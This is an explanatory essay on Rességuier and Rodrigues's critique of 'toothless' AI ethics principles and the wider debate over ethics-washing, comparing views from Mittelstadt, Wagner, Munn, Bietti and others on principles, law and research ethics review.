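# Rességuier and Rodrigues's "AI ethics should not remain toothless!" and the debate over ethics-washing

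## AI ethics principles and the complaint that they lack force

In July 2020, Anaïs Rességuier and Rowena Rodrigues published a short commentary, *AI ethics should not remain toothless!*, in the journal *Big Data & Society*. They argued that AI ethics, the study of how people ought to build and use artificial intelligence, had shrunk to lists of principles that stand in for law without its force. As a result, they argued, it was largely ineffective and easy for companies to manipulate. They believed that the real strength of ethics, its "teeth", is open and critical attention to new situations, and that the field was barely using it.

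AI ethics principles are short, general statements, such as "be transparent" or "do no harm", meant to guide how people build and use AI. By 2020 companies and governments had issued a great many of them, and critics had been complaining for about two years that they had little effect.

### The wave of principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 AI ethics guidelines from around the world and found that 88% had appeared after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Most of the rest came from universities, international bodies, professional societies and non-profits, but one came from a federation of trade unions and one from a political party. More than a third came from the United States and the United Kingdom. None came from an African or South American country acting on its own.

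Four years later, *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200 documents from 37 countries. Sixty-one date from 2018, and nearly two thirds from 2017 to 2019. Governments and companies again produced the most, with 24% each. Corrêa and colleagues call the period the "AI ethics boom" and suggest, without claiming to prove it, that scandals contributed to it. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and the press reported that Cambridge Analytica had used personal data without consent to target political advertising.

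Five principles appeared in more than half of the documents that Jobin and colleagues read: transparency (73 of 84), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, which means avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). No principle appeared in all of them, and solidarity appeared in only six. Corrêa and colleagues sorted the principles in their larger collection into 17 groups and found that much the same ones were most common, along with reliability and safety.

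Part of this agreement was only in wording. Jobin and colleagues found that companies mostly proposed technical solutions for achieving transparency, while data protection offices and non-profits were the main advocates of audits. Some issuers understood justice as the removal of bias from data, others as a person's right to challenge a decision. The principles could also conflict, since a developer who wants larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias may have to give people less control over their own data. It remained unclear which principle should take priority in such a case, or who should enforce any of them.

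Nearly all of these documents are soft law, meaning rules and guidelines that state obligations but that no court enforces. Corrêa and colleagues classed 98% of their sample as soft law, while 4.5% proposed binding rules that courts and authorities can enforce (a document could do both). Many issuers have no power to legislate, but that does not fully explain the pattern, since only 18.7% of the documents from governments proposed binding rules. The common method was principlism, an approach to ethics that works mainly by stating general principles and applying them to cases, but only 2% of the documents offered practical tools for applying them.

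Rességuier (2023), in *The need for an interdisciplinary approach to AI research*, introduced AI ethics to a workshop using examples from a range of issuers. One is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019, written by a group of 52 experts whom the European Commission had appointed. Another is the recommendation that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in May 2019, with five principles and five recommendations to governments (text in OECD 2019). In June 2019, Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues reported in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* that the Trump administration and six non-member states had endorsed the OECD recommendation, and that ministers of the G20 group of major economies had agreed on a non-binding set of principles derived from it.

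Her corporate example was Google, which published its principles in June 2018, three months after news broke of its contract to supply the Pentagon with computer vision software for combat zones. Rodrigo Ochigame describes this chronology in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019). Google has since changed its principles.

### Ethics-washing

Ethics-washing means displaying ethical commitments to improve one's image or avoid regulation, without changing one's conduct. The term was in use by spring 2018. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits it to Chris Marsden, who spoke at a conference in Cambridge that May.

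Ben Wagner, a researcher on technology and human rights, thought that much of the debate about ethics gave policymakers an easy alternative to government regulation. He called ethics "the new 'industry self-regulation'". He reports that on one conference panel, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company acted and blamed the British government for the transfer of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

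Wagner also criticized the European Commission's plan to base ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asked why the Commission didn't simply call for those rights to be implemented in digital technology. As ethical guidance, they become "potential fundamental rights", which nobody can claim in court.

He did not reject ethics, though, and proposed minimum criteria for telling a serious framework from a decorative one. A serious framework's makers should involve outsiders early and regularly, accept independent oversight, make decisions transparently and justify their choice of values. They should not let ethics replace fundamental or human rights, and they should state what happens when their commitments conflict with the law.

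The next prominent accusation came from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019), a member of the EU's expert group. In slides for the European Parliament in March 2019, he defined ethics-washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. This differs a little from the definition above, because a company could keep every promise it makes and still be ethics-washing by Metzinger's definition if it makes them to hold off a law.

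Metzinger complained that industry dominated the group. Companies held 23 of the 52 seats, and he counted only four philosophers. The guidelines had also lost their "red lines", the non-negotiable limits on the use of AI. A participant in the discussions told the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, for its *No red lines*, that the head of Digitaleurope had made sure the term disappeared. Digitaleurope is a lobby association whose members include Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, and its head did not want to comment. In an op-ed that April, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject.

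Ochigame, who had spent 14 months as a graduate student researcher in the AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, went further and described the promotion of "ethical AI" as a strategic lobbying effort. On this account, technology companies can accept purely voluntary principles or moderate laws that require technical adjustments. Some large firms may even prefer such laws, because they can afford compliance teams that smaller rivals cannot. But companies oppose laws that restrict or ban a profitable technology. For example, four American cities banned facial recognition in 2019, while Microsoft lobbied, most notably in Washington state, for milder legislation with requirements such as tests for bias.

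The Intercept also printed private correspondence. In one message, Joichi Ito, then the lab's director, complained about the Partnership on AI, which five large technology companies had founded. He wrote that it would "water down" the lab's objections to software that scores defendants to help decide whether to jail them before trial.

Together, these critics describe how a company facing the prospect of regulation, often after a scandal, adopts principles flexible enough that hardly any product would plainly breach them. The company then cites them as proof that it is acting responsibly. This gives legislators who are unsure what to do a reason to wait, and it weakens the case for binding rules.

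The last step is the hardest to document. Ochigame's evidence is timing, emails and meetings, including one in which Ito and a founder of the Partnership described promoting AI ethics as a "whitewashing" effort. This is good evidence of what insiders believed, but it does not show that any legislature dropped a bill because of a list of principles, and the four city bans passed in the middle of the wave. Still, the accusation was common enough by the start of 2020 that Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warned against the opposite error of dismissing ethics altogether.

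### The comparison with medicine

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, gave reasons to doubt that principles would achieve much even if a company were sincere about them.

Mittelstadt compared AI ethics with medicine, where principlism began. Abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, had exposed the weakness of doctors' traditional professional morality. Principlism gave doctors and research ethics committees, which review research projects and can reject them, a common language for hard cases. Its four principles are respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. The EU's expert group arrived at a similar set: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. The resemblance lent AI ethics some credibility, but Mittelstadt thought it was misleading because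 AI development lacks four things that principles in medicine depend on.

AI development lacks medicine's common aims and fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to put another person's interests first. Doctor and patient both want the patient to be well, at some fundamental level, and the doctor owes the patient loyalty. An AI company owes its main fiduciary duty to its shareholders and has no comparable duty to the people its products affect. Mittelstadt concedes that hospitals also face commercial pressure, but they work under strict regulation that protects patients from it.

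AI development also lacks a professional history with settled norms. Physicians have had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, and have revised their codes after disasters. AI developers come from many disciplines with different habits, and the codes of their two largest professional associations, the IEEE and the ACM, are still short and theoretical.

AI ethics also lacks proven methods for turning principles into practice. Medicine does this through ethics committees, licensing schemes and precedents. A developer told to make a system "fair" must choose between conflicting meanings of the word, which lead to different systems, and has no agreed procedure for choosing. Mittelstadt worries that broad consensus on the word conceals the disagreement over its meaning and postpones it.

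Finally, AI developers face little legal or professional accountability. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice suit or lose the licence to practise, whereas a programmer expelled by the IEEE or the ACM can keep programming. This matters because a meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites found that a code of ethics has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless an organisation builds it into its culture and actively enforces it.

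A developer can sign up to principles without giving anything up, and doing so can immediately improve its reputation. Mittelstadt adds that such declarations give policymakers a reason not to pursue new regulation. Principles could therefore weaken the case for regulation even if nobody intended them to, so corporate motives matter less than the charge of ethics-washing suggests.

Principles can therefore be useful. They have influenced medicine, where institutions support them, and several of Mittelstadt's proposals would supply the institutions that AI lacks, including binding accountability structures and licences for developers of high-risk AI. He ends by calling ethics "a process, not a destination". Rességuier and Rodrigues would agree, but they trace the fault to the underlying idea of ethics, which they call, after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a law conception of ethics.

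### The authors

Rességuier and Rodrigues have experience writing ethics guidance. Both have worked at Trilateral Research, a company in the United Kingdom and Ireland that builds AI systems for customers in fields such as law enforcement, defence and health, and also sells research, data protection and cybersecurity services. Rodrigues, then its head of innovation and research services, describes it as an "ethical AI company" in *Looking back, moving forward* (2022). Such a firm benefits when clients and public funders take ethics seriously, which is relevant when its staff defend ethics against the charge that it is useless.

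Rességuier and Rodrigues published the commentary while both were involved in SIENNA, a research project on the ethics of new technologies that ran from October 2017 to March 2021 with about €4 million from the European Union. According to CORDIS, the EU's public record of the research it funds, the project was to identify the ethical and human rights problems of human genomics, human enhancement, and AI and robotics, then produce a framework for each as a basis for research ethics protocols, professional codes and better law. SIENNA delivered its proposals on AI and robotics in February 2021 (Resseguier, Brey et al., 2021). Rességuier was a lead contributor to them, and Rodrigues was one of the reviewers.

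Some of this guidance has more force than a company's list of principles. Philip Brey, another lead contributor, told CORDIS that the European Commission would use SIENNA's research ethics guidelines for AI when it reviews projects for Horizon Europe, its research funding programme. Rességuier points out in the abstract of her 2023 talk that the Commission can withdraw funding from researchers who ignore the requirements of that review.

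## Rességuier and Rodrigues's argument and how they developed it

Rességuier and Rodrigues's complaint was more basic than Mittelstadt's. They thought that the people writing AI ethics principles had misunderstood what ethics is for. The abstract of *AI ethics should not remain toothless!* and later restatements, by the authors and by others, support this reconstruction of their argument:

1. Principles dominate AI ethics.
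2. Lists of principles treat ethics as a softer version of law. The authors call this a "law conception of ethics".
3. Ethics of this kind has neither the force of law nor the critical power that ethics could have, which is to help people think clearly about situations they haven't met before.
4. Anyone who wants to avoid binding limits, and companies especially, can therefore offer ethics in place of law.
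5. Legislators should make the binding rules. Ethicists should recover what ethics does well, which is to notice what is new in a situation and what it calls for.

Pär Segerdahl, who edits the Ethics Blog at Uppsala University's Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics, read Rességuier and Rodrigues as worried about ethics-washing but more worried about unclear thinking. AI keeps producing new situations, such as new ways for companies to monitor people and new forms of dependence on technology. "Do no harm" covers all of these, but it does not help a developer notice that a new kind of dependence is a harm. *A Rossian Method for Applying Principles in AI* (Andes, Lau and colleagues, 2024) quotes Rességuier and Rodrigues's description of ethics as a tool against "cognitive and perceptive inertia", the habit that stops people from seeing how a case differs from earlier ones. Rességuier and Rodrigues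 see the value of ethics in its "constant renewed ability to see the new".

The move from the third step to the fourth assumes that a list of principles can pass for regulation because it looks like regulation. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that Rességuier and Rodrigues's alternative would be harder for companies to misuse. A company could employ ethicists, hold workshops and announce that it is constantly reflecting on new situations. Its critics would then have even less to hold it to than if it had published principles.

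### Anscombe's law conception of ethics

The phrase "law conception of ethics" comes from Anscombe's *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), which attacked the English moral philosophy of her day. She used it for the view that divine law requires whatever a person must do to conform to the virtues and so avoid being bad as a human being. Jews, Stoics and Christians could hold this view because they believed in God as a lawgiver. Christianity was dominant for so long that words such as "ought" came to suggest a verdict on a person's action, like a court's finding of guilty or not guilty.

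Many later philosophers gave up the divine lawgiver but kept the words. Anscombe compared this to a society that had abolished and forgotten criminal law and courts but still called people "criminal". The word would keep its emotional force without having a clear meaning. She had no objection to the ordinary "ought", as in "a machine ought to be oiled", which means that it runs badly without oil. But she thought philosophers should drop the special moral "ought" if they psychologically could, and she pointed to Aristotle as proof that one can do ethics without it. Instead of calling an action "morally wrong", one can call it unjust.

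Rességuier and Rodrigues use the phrase differently from Anscombe. They mean the law of states, and they do not suggest that moral obligation has become meaningless. Their own later recommendations list things that ethicists, companies and legislators "should" do. Secular philosophers cannot bring back the lawgiver in Anscombe's account, but Rességuier and Rodrigues's objection is the practical one about enforcement, which a parliament can address by passing an AI law.

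The two arguments do share the idea of legal language with no authority behind it. Anscombe thought Immanuel Kant's idea of "legislating for oneself" was absurd, because legislation requires a legislator with superior power. She compared it to calling each of a person's decisions a vote that passed by one to nil. Her objection fits corporate principles especially well when a company writes its own principles and judges its own compliance.

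The comparison with law also has a weakness. Law is more than a set of general statements, because judges apply statutes to particular cases, hear evidence and sometimes find that an old rule fits a new situation badly. AI ethics principles are general, as statutes are, but they have no equivalent of a judge to apply them. One could therefore argue that AI ethics imitates law too little, which would bring the diagnosis closer to Mittelstadt's point about missing institutions. Rességuier's later work moves in this direction by relying on committees that interpret general rules for particular projects.

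### Attention, care and power

In 2021 Rességuier and Rodrigues added a second criticism, that AI ethics is too abstract. *Ethics as attention to context* draws on the ethics of care, a feminist tradition that the psychologist Carol Gilligan began in the 1980s and that starts from particular situations and relationships. The essay appeared in Open Research Europe, a journal that publishes its peer reviews. One reviewer approved the second version and two approved it with reservations.

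Care ethicists hold that better drafting cannot make principlism less abstract, because reaching a general and impartial principle requires leaving out the details of people's lives. Rességuier and Rodrigues give the example of the philosopher John Rawls, who asked his readers to choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own race, gender or wealth. This is meant to prevent bias, but it also hides the inequalities that an ethicist may most need to see. They quote the French philosopher Sandra Laugier, who wrote that care puts "the reality of inequality before the idealness of principles".

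They connect this with the "privilege hazard", Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein's term in *Data Feminism* (2020) for the idea that people with good educations, respected credentials and professional success tend to be bad at recognising oppression. If such people write the principles, a list that seems neutral may cover only the problems they were in a position to notice.

Two of Rességuier and Rodrigues's examples concern the physical side of AI. The word "cloud" makes data storage sound immaterial, although it depends on large data centres that consume a great deal of energy. Companies also present AI as automatic when micro-workers do part of the work. These workers prepare, label and check data through platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, for very low pay and without social security. A third example is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found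 that commercial facial recognition systems worked best for white men and worst for Black women.

Attention in this sense includes looking at how people made a system and its data, and at where others will use it. People working with crime data should ask what past injustices shaped the records, and those working with health data should know that white men are over-represented in it, which could mean worse care for everyone else. Rességuier and Rodrigues support a proposal by Gebru and colleagues to document each dataset's purpose, composition, method of collection and recommended uses. They also cite Peter Asaro, who wanted teams that design predictive policing systems to include social scientists and experts on policing, and to let them shape the final design.

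Rességuier and Rodrigues also want ethicists to pay attention to power. This means considering who gains from self-regulation, avoiding producing tools that companies can misuse, and recognising when self-regulation will not work. They cite the campaign group Access Now, which warned that an ethics-based approach to facial recognition would leave millions of people exposed to human rights violations with little recourse. In such a case, an attentive ethicist should conclude that the problem requires law. This repeats the fifth step of the 2020 argument and adds a reason that comes from the ethicist's own work.

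These examples show that people in AI ethics overlooked serious harms, but not that principles caused the oversight. A list of principles could include one about energy use or working conditions. *Gender Shades* arguably supports both sides. It took attention for Buolamwini and Gebru to think of comparing error rates by skin colour and gender, but anyone who calls the result unfair is relying on something like a principle of equal treatment.

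Rességuier and Rodrigues can accept this, because by 2021 they presented attention as a complement to principles. They wrote that the principled approach "brings value to the field", which is milder than their 2020 abstract, which described AI ethics as "trapped" in that approach.

The essay ends with recommendations for six audiences. Among them are these:

- AI ethicists should engage with the communities that AI affects, especially the most vulnerable, and consider its effects from their perspective.
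- Companies should provide a safe environment for whistle-blowers and union members.
- Researchers and developers should consider not building a system at all if its ethical and social problems are too severe and too difficult to mitigate.
- Policymakers should require or encourage assessments of a system's ethical, social, environmental and human rights impacts before, during and after its deployment.
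- Public funding bodies should pay for social science research on the effects of AI.

An ethicist can bring about few of these by paying attention. Whistle-blowers need legal protection or a cooperative employer, and mandatory assessments require legislation.

### Whether attention can give guidance

Rességuier and Rodrigues themselves raise the objection that if ethics is mainly attention to particular situations, it is hard to see how anyone could give ethical guidance in advance. They reply that their recommendations are meant to create the conditions in which a person, such as a developer facing an engineering problem in a particular company, can work out the right course of action, rather than to prescribe what to do in a given case. They call this developing people's "normative capacity", a term they borrow from the French philosopher Georges Canguilhem, meaning the ability to make,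 judge and change norms rather than follow them.

Rességuier and Rodrigues think this makes ethics less patronising. An employee of a large technology company had complained to the SIENNA project about ethicists "coming on high horse" with fixed ideas of what engineers should do. Rességuier and Rodrigues also cite a 2019 survey by Catherine Miller and Rachel Coldicutt, in which 79% of technology workers agreed it is important to consider the consequences of new technologies for people and society. Among those working in AI, 81% wanted more opportunities to assess the effects of their products. On their view, ethicists should strengthen an ability developers already have, for example through impact assessments and practical guidance documents.

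Rességuier and Rodrigues still see a place for general rules, which they say can provide "the broad lines" but cannot settle what to do in a specific situation. They refer to an October 2020 workshop with members of European research ethics committees, which made clear that even a committee with good guidelines needs people who can interpret them for the project under review.

This reply shows that the position is consistent, but it is less helpful for telling good judgement from bad. Two attentive developers can disagree about whether to release a system, and a survey in which most workers call consequences important shows that they are willing to think about them, not that they do it well. Some of the recommendations also depend on standards from elsewhere. For example, the authors say that developers should report AI technologies that violate human rights, which requires some idea of what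 those rights are.

Andes and colleagues quote the 2020 commentary with approval and then propose a method based on principles. They follow the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several duties, all of which matter and none of which always overrides the others. They list six principles for digital technology, and when two conflict, a person should judge by intuition which is stronger in that case. Their example is a proposal for street lampposts with face recognition and audio recording. The lampposts could help solve crimes but would record passers-by without consent. Andes and colleagues judge that respect for people's choices outweighs the benefit, so the city should not install them.

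Some critics find this method too subjective. Andes and colleagues answer that ethical disagreement may be impossible to eliminate, and that their method at least focuses it. Rességuier and Rodrigues could defend attention in the same way, but unlike Andes and colleagues, they don't give people a list of things to consider.

In practice, then, the two approaches are closer than they first appear, because both combine general considerations with judgement about the particular case. The main difference is that Rességuier and Rodrigues also want people to question the list and look for what it leaves out. In the lamppost case, that might mean asking which neighbourhoods would get the lampposts first and how the police have treated the people who live there.

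Their own project also combined attention with other tools. *Multi-stakeholder Strategy and Practical Tools for Ethical AI and Robotics* (Rességuier, Brey and colleagues, 2021) contains six documents, the last of which is an early version of the attention essay. One of the others gives 27 research ethics guidelines, grouped under headings such as fairness, transparency, and social and environmental well-being. Another explains how to build ethical requirements into a system's design, and another proposes certificates for products, for their installation in a workplace, and for staff.

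The product certificate fits badly with ethics as attention, because it would certify a system as ethical before anyone knew where it would be used. The installation certificate partly corrects this, because the system is checked where people work with it. The report had many contributors, so it is weak evidence of what Rességuier and Rodrigues personally thought about certification, but it does show that they were willing to publish their criticism of principles alongside more guidelines.

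### Norms and the capacity to change them

In *Power and inequalities* (2023), Rességuier gives rules a more definite place than before. She distinguishes two relations between ethics and power. Ethics as soft law is meant to limit abuses of power ("power over"), while ethics as constantly renewed attention promotes people's capacity to act ("power to"). She also calls for institutions such as research ethics committees to apply ethics, with mechanisms to ensure compliance.

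In her November 2023 talk, Rességuier divides ethics along similar lines into norms, such as the principles of transparency and responsibility, and an ongoing process of attention and reflection, which corresponds to Canguilhem's normative capacity. Reflection produces and changes norms, which in turn give it structure. She argues that AI ethics has weakened both by confusing them. Companies can easily manipulate the weakened norms, and the reflection is superficial and leaves context and power relations unexamined.

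A company that treats a norm as a subject for discussion can discuss it indefinitely without complying. If it treats reflection as checking items on a list, people may never ask whether the list is any good. Separating norms from reflection would let an institution insist on the norms it has while giving people time and permission to criticise them.

*Quelle éthique pour quelle IA ?* (2024) draws a similar distinction using an analogy from cinema. It compares moral and legal codes to the still images that make up a film, and the human ability to create, judge and overturn such codes to the film's movement, which never stops at any one image.

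Rességuier hopes to combine norms and reflection in research ethics committees. Rességuier and Ufert (2024), in *AI research ethics is in its infancy*, call ethics review a powerful but underdeveloped way to make AI ethics effective in research. In *Research Ethics Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Rességuier (2024) proposes that researchers should have to meet set requirements or risk losing their funding. The requirements would include red lines to prevent harms such as mass surveillance and discrimination. The review should also leave room for open reflection. Applicants could submit a statement about their project's likely effects on society, or discuss the system with an expert at several stages of its development.

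The changes Rességuier proposes in her 2023 slides would affect research ethics as well as AI ethics. Traditional review concentrates on study participants and often consists of one check at the start. She wants review to continue throughout the project, consider effects on society after deployment, and extend to industry.

Parts of the model already exist at the European Research Council, which funds research for the EU. Before it signs a grant, the ERC has independent experts examine the proposal and the applicant's ethics self-assessment. According to its *Ethics guidance*, the council may ask researchers to appoint an ethics adviser or board, and in exceptional cases they may have to change a project's scope, objectives or methods.

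Many of the requirements would come from the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft when Rességuier and Ufert wrote. The draft did not apply to scientific research, but they expected it to influence researchers who planned to bring a product to market or needed to test one in real conditions. The EU enacted the law in 2024, and it may affect research more directly than they expected. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers whose work falls outside the Act's research exceptions must comply with it in full, and that fines can reach €35 million. The position paper *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2026) argues that the Act's obligations could apply in many more cases than the AI community realises.

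### The two meanings of "teeth"

In 2020 Rességuier and Rodrigues used "teeth" to mean the power of ethics to reveal and criticise, rather than the usual sense of enforcement. Their abstract says that ethics already has "powerful teeth", which would make no sense if teeth were sanctions, since AI ethics had hardly any. By 2024, however, Rességuier was using the word in its usual sense, and attributed the charge that AI ethics is "toothless" to its lack of enforcement mechanisms.

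The difference matters because attention provides only critical insight. Critics who complain that companies break their principles with impunity will not be satisfied if ethicists get better at noticing it. Insight can lead to action, as it did when Google employees protested against the company's Pentagon contract, which Google then decided not to renew. Rességuier and Rodrigues cite the protest as a reason to protect whistle-blowers. But the protesters had some leverage because Google needed their work, and a micro-worker with the same insight would have had much less.

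The two-part model of 2024 largely answers this objection for publicly funded research. Norms backed by the threat of losing a grant provide enforcement, and open reflection provides the insight. This is a concession, though, because Rességuier says that research ethics of this kind takes the shape of "soft law", and in 2020 she and Rodrigues had blamed the weakness of AI ethics on treating it as a softer version of law. The two positions are compatible if the fault lay in soft law without sanctions, and in mistaking soft law for the whole of ethics. That reading is reasonable, but it means that the norms get their force from the funder's control of the money.

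Enforcement could also get in the way of reflection. A researcher who might lose a grant has a reason to describe the project's risks as manageable, and may be less candid with a committee than with a colleague who has no say over the funding.

The model is weakest for companies that pay for their own research, because they have no grant to lose. In 2021 Rességuier and Rodrigues recommended that companies create research ethics committees and that policymakers encourage them to do so. But a company that sets up its own committee can usually overrule it or close it down, unless the law prevents it.

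## Other answers to ethics-washing

Rességuier and Rodrigues want to change what people in AI mean by ethics. Other critics put more hope in law, in better use of AI ethics principles, in moral philosophy or in politics. Nearly all of them want binding rules of some kind. They disagree mainly about what ethics is for and whether the principles help or get in the way.

### Relying on law

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, makes three charges against the principles. The first is that they are meaningless, because words such as "fairness" and "sustainability" cover incompatible aims. Even the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI as sustainable, and a company can decide on a product first and then define "justice" to fit it. The second is that they are isolated, because they enter an industry and an education system that give ethics little attention. In a survey of more than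 200 experienced women in Silicon Valley, 60% reported unwanted sexual advances, and a code that covers only the product does not address the culture behind it. The third is that they are toothless, because there is no penalty for breaking them. The outside council that Google announced in 2019 to review its AI projects, for example, had no power to stop one.

Munn adds that work on principles does harm by taking money and expertise away from better uses. This claim is harder to accept, because the article doesn't estimate the sums or show where they would otherwise have gone.

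Munn recommends two alternatives to principles, one broader and one narrower. The broader one, "AI justice", means examining how racism, sexism and economic power shape a technology, and having organisations work with the groups it affects. The narrower one focuses on accuracy and auditing, which produce results that people can check. Lawsuits, fines or bans would enforce accountability.

Rességuier and Rodrigues support much of this, including the dataset documentation that Munn praises. The two positions are closer than the word "uselessness" implies, because Munn uses "ethics" in its dictionary sense, a set of moral principles. His argument therefore doesn't apply to ethics as attention, and AI justice looks much like that kind of ethics.

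Nicholas Kluge Corrêa, who led the review of 200 AI ethics documents, makes a more specific case for law with De Oliveira and Massmann in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They argue that bioethics succeeded mainly because legislators wrote its conclusions into law. Most countries ban human cloning, for example, and health professionals answer to professional councils as well as to courts. It is unclear whom such rules would bind in software, since many countries, including Brazil, do not regulate programming as a profession. Corrêa and colleagues would therefore start by regulating developers and making ethics part of their training.

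They doubt that developers will take on this responsibility unprompted. They cite interviews by Ville Vakkuri and colleagues at three Finnish healthcare start-ups, where one answer was "Our responsibility is to keep the project on schedule". They also criticise an AI bill that Brazil's Chamber of Deputies approved in September 2021, because it relied on principles rather than prohibitions and sanctions. Relying on law therefore carries a risk, since a legislature can pass a statute as vague as a company's code.

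Corrêa and colleagues agree with Rességuier and Rodrigues that ethics should not be a soft version of law, but they focus on the legal side. A licence has an advantage over attention because an engineer who could lose it has a reason to refuse an order, although the manager who gives the order may not need a licence.

In *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, Delacroix and Wagner (2021) argue that ethics and law support each other rather than compete for the same role. Three years earlier, Ben Wagner had called ethics the new self-regulation. The paper defines ethics as the open question of how people should live, which has no final answer because people and their circumstances change. Law restrains those who would otherwise narrow the possible answers, and ethics, as the law's "critical best friend", involves questioning the law in turn.

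Delacroix and Wagner take British medicine as their model. Under the Bolam test, set out in a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors accepts the practice as proper. Critics complained that judges were leaving ethical questions to the profession. Delacroix and Wagner find this less worrying when the profession works out its standards collectively and with the public. Until 1995, the guidance of the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, mainly described the misconduct for which a doctor could lose their registration. It then began to set out what good practice requires.

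Delacroix and Wagner want computing to have professional bodies that are willing to expel members, and licences for high-risk uses. They examined Quebec's Bill 29 of 2019, which proposed licensing requirements that could have covered almost any computer system. A coalition that included Microsoft lobbied against the bill. Delacroix and Wagner also thought it was too broad, and would start with a short list of risky uses, such as data tools for election campaigns, and extend it slowly.

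Like Rességuier and Rodrigues, they see ethics as something people have to keep doing. But they distrust approaches that leave it to gifted individuals. They point out that Google's old motto, "don't be evil", meant in practice that the company avoided whatever its co-founder Sergey Brin said was evil. Ethics as attention has the same problem if it depends on one perceptive developer. Rességuier's later reliance on review committees partly solves this.

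### Keeping principles

Defenders of principles think critics have overlooked that a principle can also serve as a starting point for rules. "Do no harm" doesn't tell a doctor whether to help a patient die, but it gives the profession a reason to debate the matter and write guidance. The critics still have a fair point, because this work is slow and people will dispute every step.

A principle can also influence a profession's culture. "Do no harm" is obvious and contains no instructions, but medical students hear it repeatedly because it affects which problems they notice and which solutions they consider. Respect for patients' autonomy was much less obvious when most doctors assumed "doctor knows best", and stating it as a principle helped to change that attitude.

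Culture also affects how well law works. If the law requires doctors to obtain informed consent, a doctor who believes in autonomy will make sure the patient understands the options, while one who doesn't will do only the legal minimum. Regulators cannot foresee every decision, and people follow rules more willingly when they believe in them. On this view, AI needs binding rules, and principles make those rules more effective.

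Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, argues that principles express general commitments of society, which apply to AI as they do to any other human activity, so it matters less that AI development is unlike medicine. Ratti also replies to Munn that critics who call principles meaningless because nobody can simply follow them are treating them as rules. Unlike rules, which override further reasoning, principles leave room for it, and each community has to turn them into standards.

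This is a good answer to the charge of meaninglessness, but it doesn't fix the lack of teeth. Medicine changed its culture with the help of ethics committees and the threat of losing a licence. A technology company that promotes people for releasing products quickly will keep teaching them to value speed, whatever its principles are. Rességuier and Rodrigues could accept most of the argument about culture, since their idea of "normative capacity" also concerns what people notice and question. They would still want people to look beyond the list of principles.

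### Defending moral philosophy

Bietti agreed that companies were misusing ethics but thought that their critics had started to dismiss ethics itself, which is what the term "ethics bashing" describes. A longer version of the argument appeared in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue of the *Journal of Social Computing*. It traces ethics bashing to three misunderstandings:

- People treat philosophy as an alternative to law, political representation and social organising.
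- They see ethics as a formal exercise that companies can easily exploit, and conclude that ethics itself is flawed.
- They regard moral reasoning as ivory-tower theorising about problems that need more practical methods.

Bietti's targets include Paul Nemitz, who asked which of AI's challenges society could safely leave to ethics and which needed enforceable rules. Bietti replies that people make moral judgements whenever they write, interpret or apply a law. Critics of ethics-washing make them too when they say that a company acts wrongly by using an ethics board to avoid regulation. They are already doing moral philosophy, and should be prepared to do it well.

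On this account, philosophy clarifies the reasons behind moral judgments. If surveillance is wrong because people who feel watched censor themselves, for example, then some personalised services may be acceptable, provided they widen people's opportunities. If it is wrong because it leads to discrimination and other harms, the remedy is to reduce those harms. If it is wrong because covert monitoring fails to treat people with respect, only a ban or near-ban will do. People who all find surveillance creepy may therefore want quite different laws.

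Bietti does not extend this defence to most ethics work inside companies. Such work rarely does society much good, because the company makes the final decisions. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020 because of political pressure after George Floyd's death, not its internal ethics process. The work also loses much of its value as inquiry if the people doing it cannot question their employer's aims. It may even mislead the public. Facebook's Oversight Board, for example, rules on disputed posts and draws attention away from the algorithms that determine what users see.

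Bietti's view is very close to Rességuier and Rodrigues's view of ethics as a way of examining things afresh. Philosophically, Bietti relies on methods such as John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their intuitions and considered judgements until they fit together, whereas Rességuier and Rodrigues draw on care ethicists who distrust Rawls's abstraction. The practical difference is probably more important. Bietti wants ethics to develop mainly outside companies and without depending on their money, while Rességuier and Rodrigues hope to strengthen the judgement of developers inside companies.

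### Making ethics political

Van Maanen (2022) argues in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* that separating ethics from its misuse is not enough. Ethicists' reliance on general theories and lists of principles may be partly to blame for how easily companies can exploit ethics.

Van Maanen draws first on Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who worked in the 1970s on an American commission to protect research subjects. Its members came from very different backgrounds but could usually agree on what to do in a specific case. They started to disagree when they moved on to moral theory. Jonsen and Toulmin therefore wanted to revive casuistry, an old method that compares a difficult case with similar ones and treats moral rules as general but not universal.

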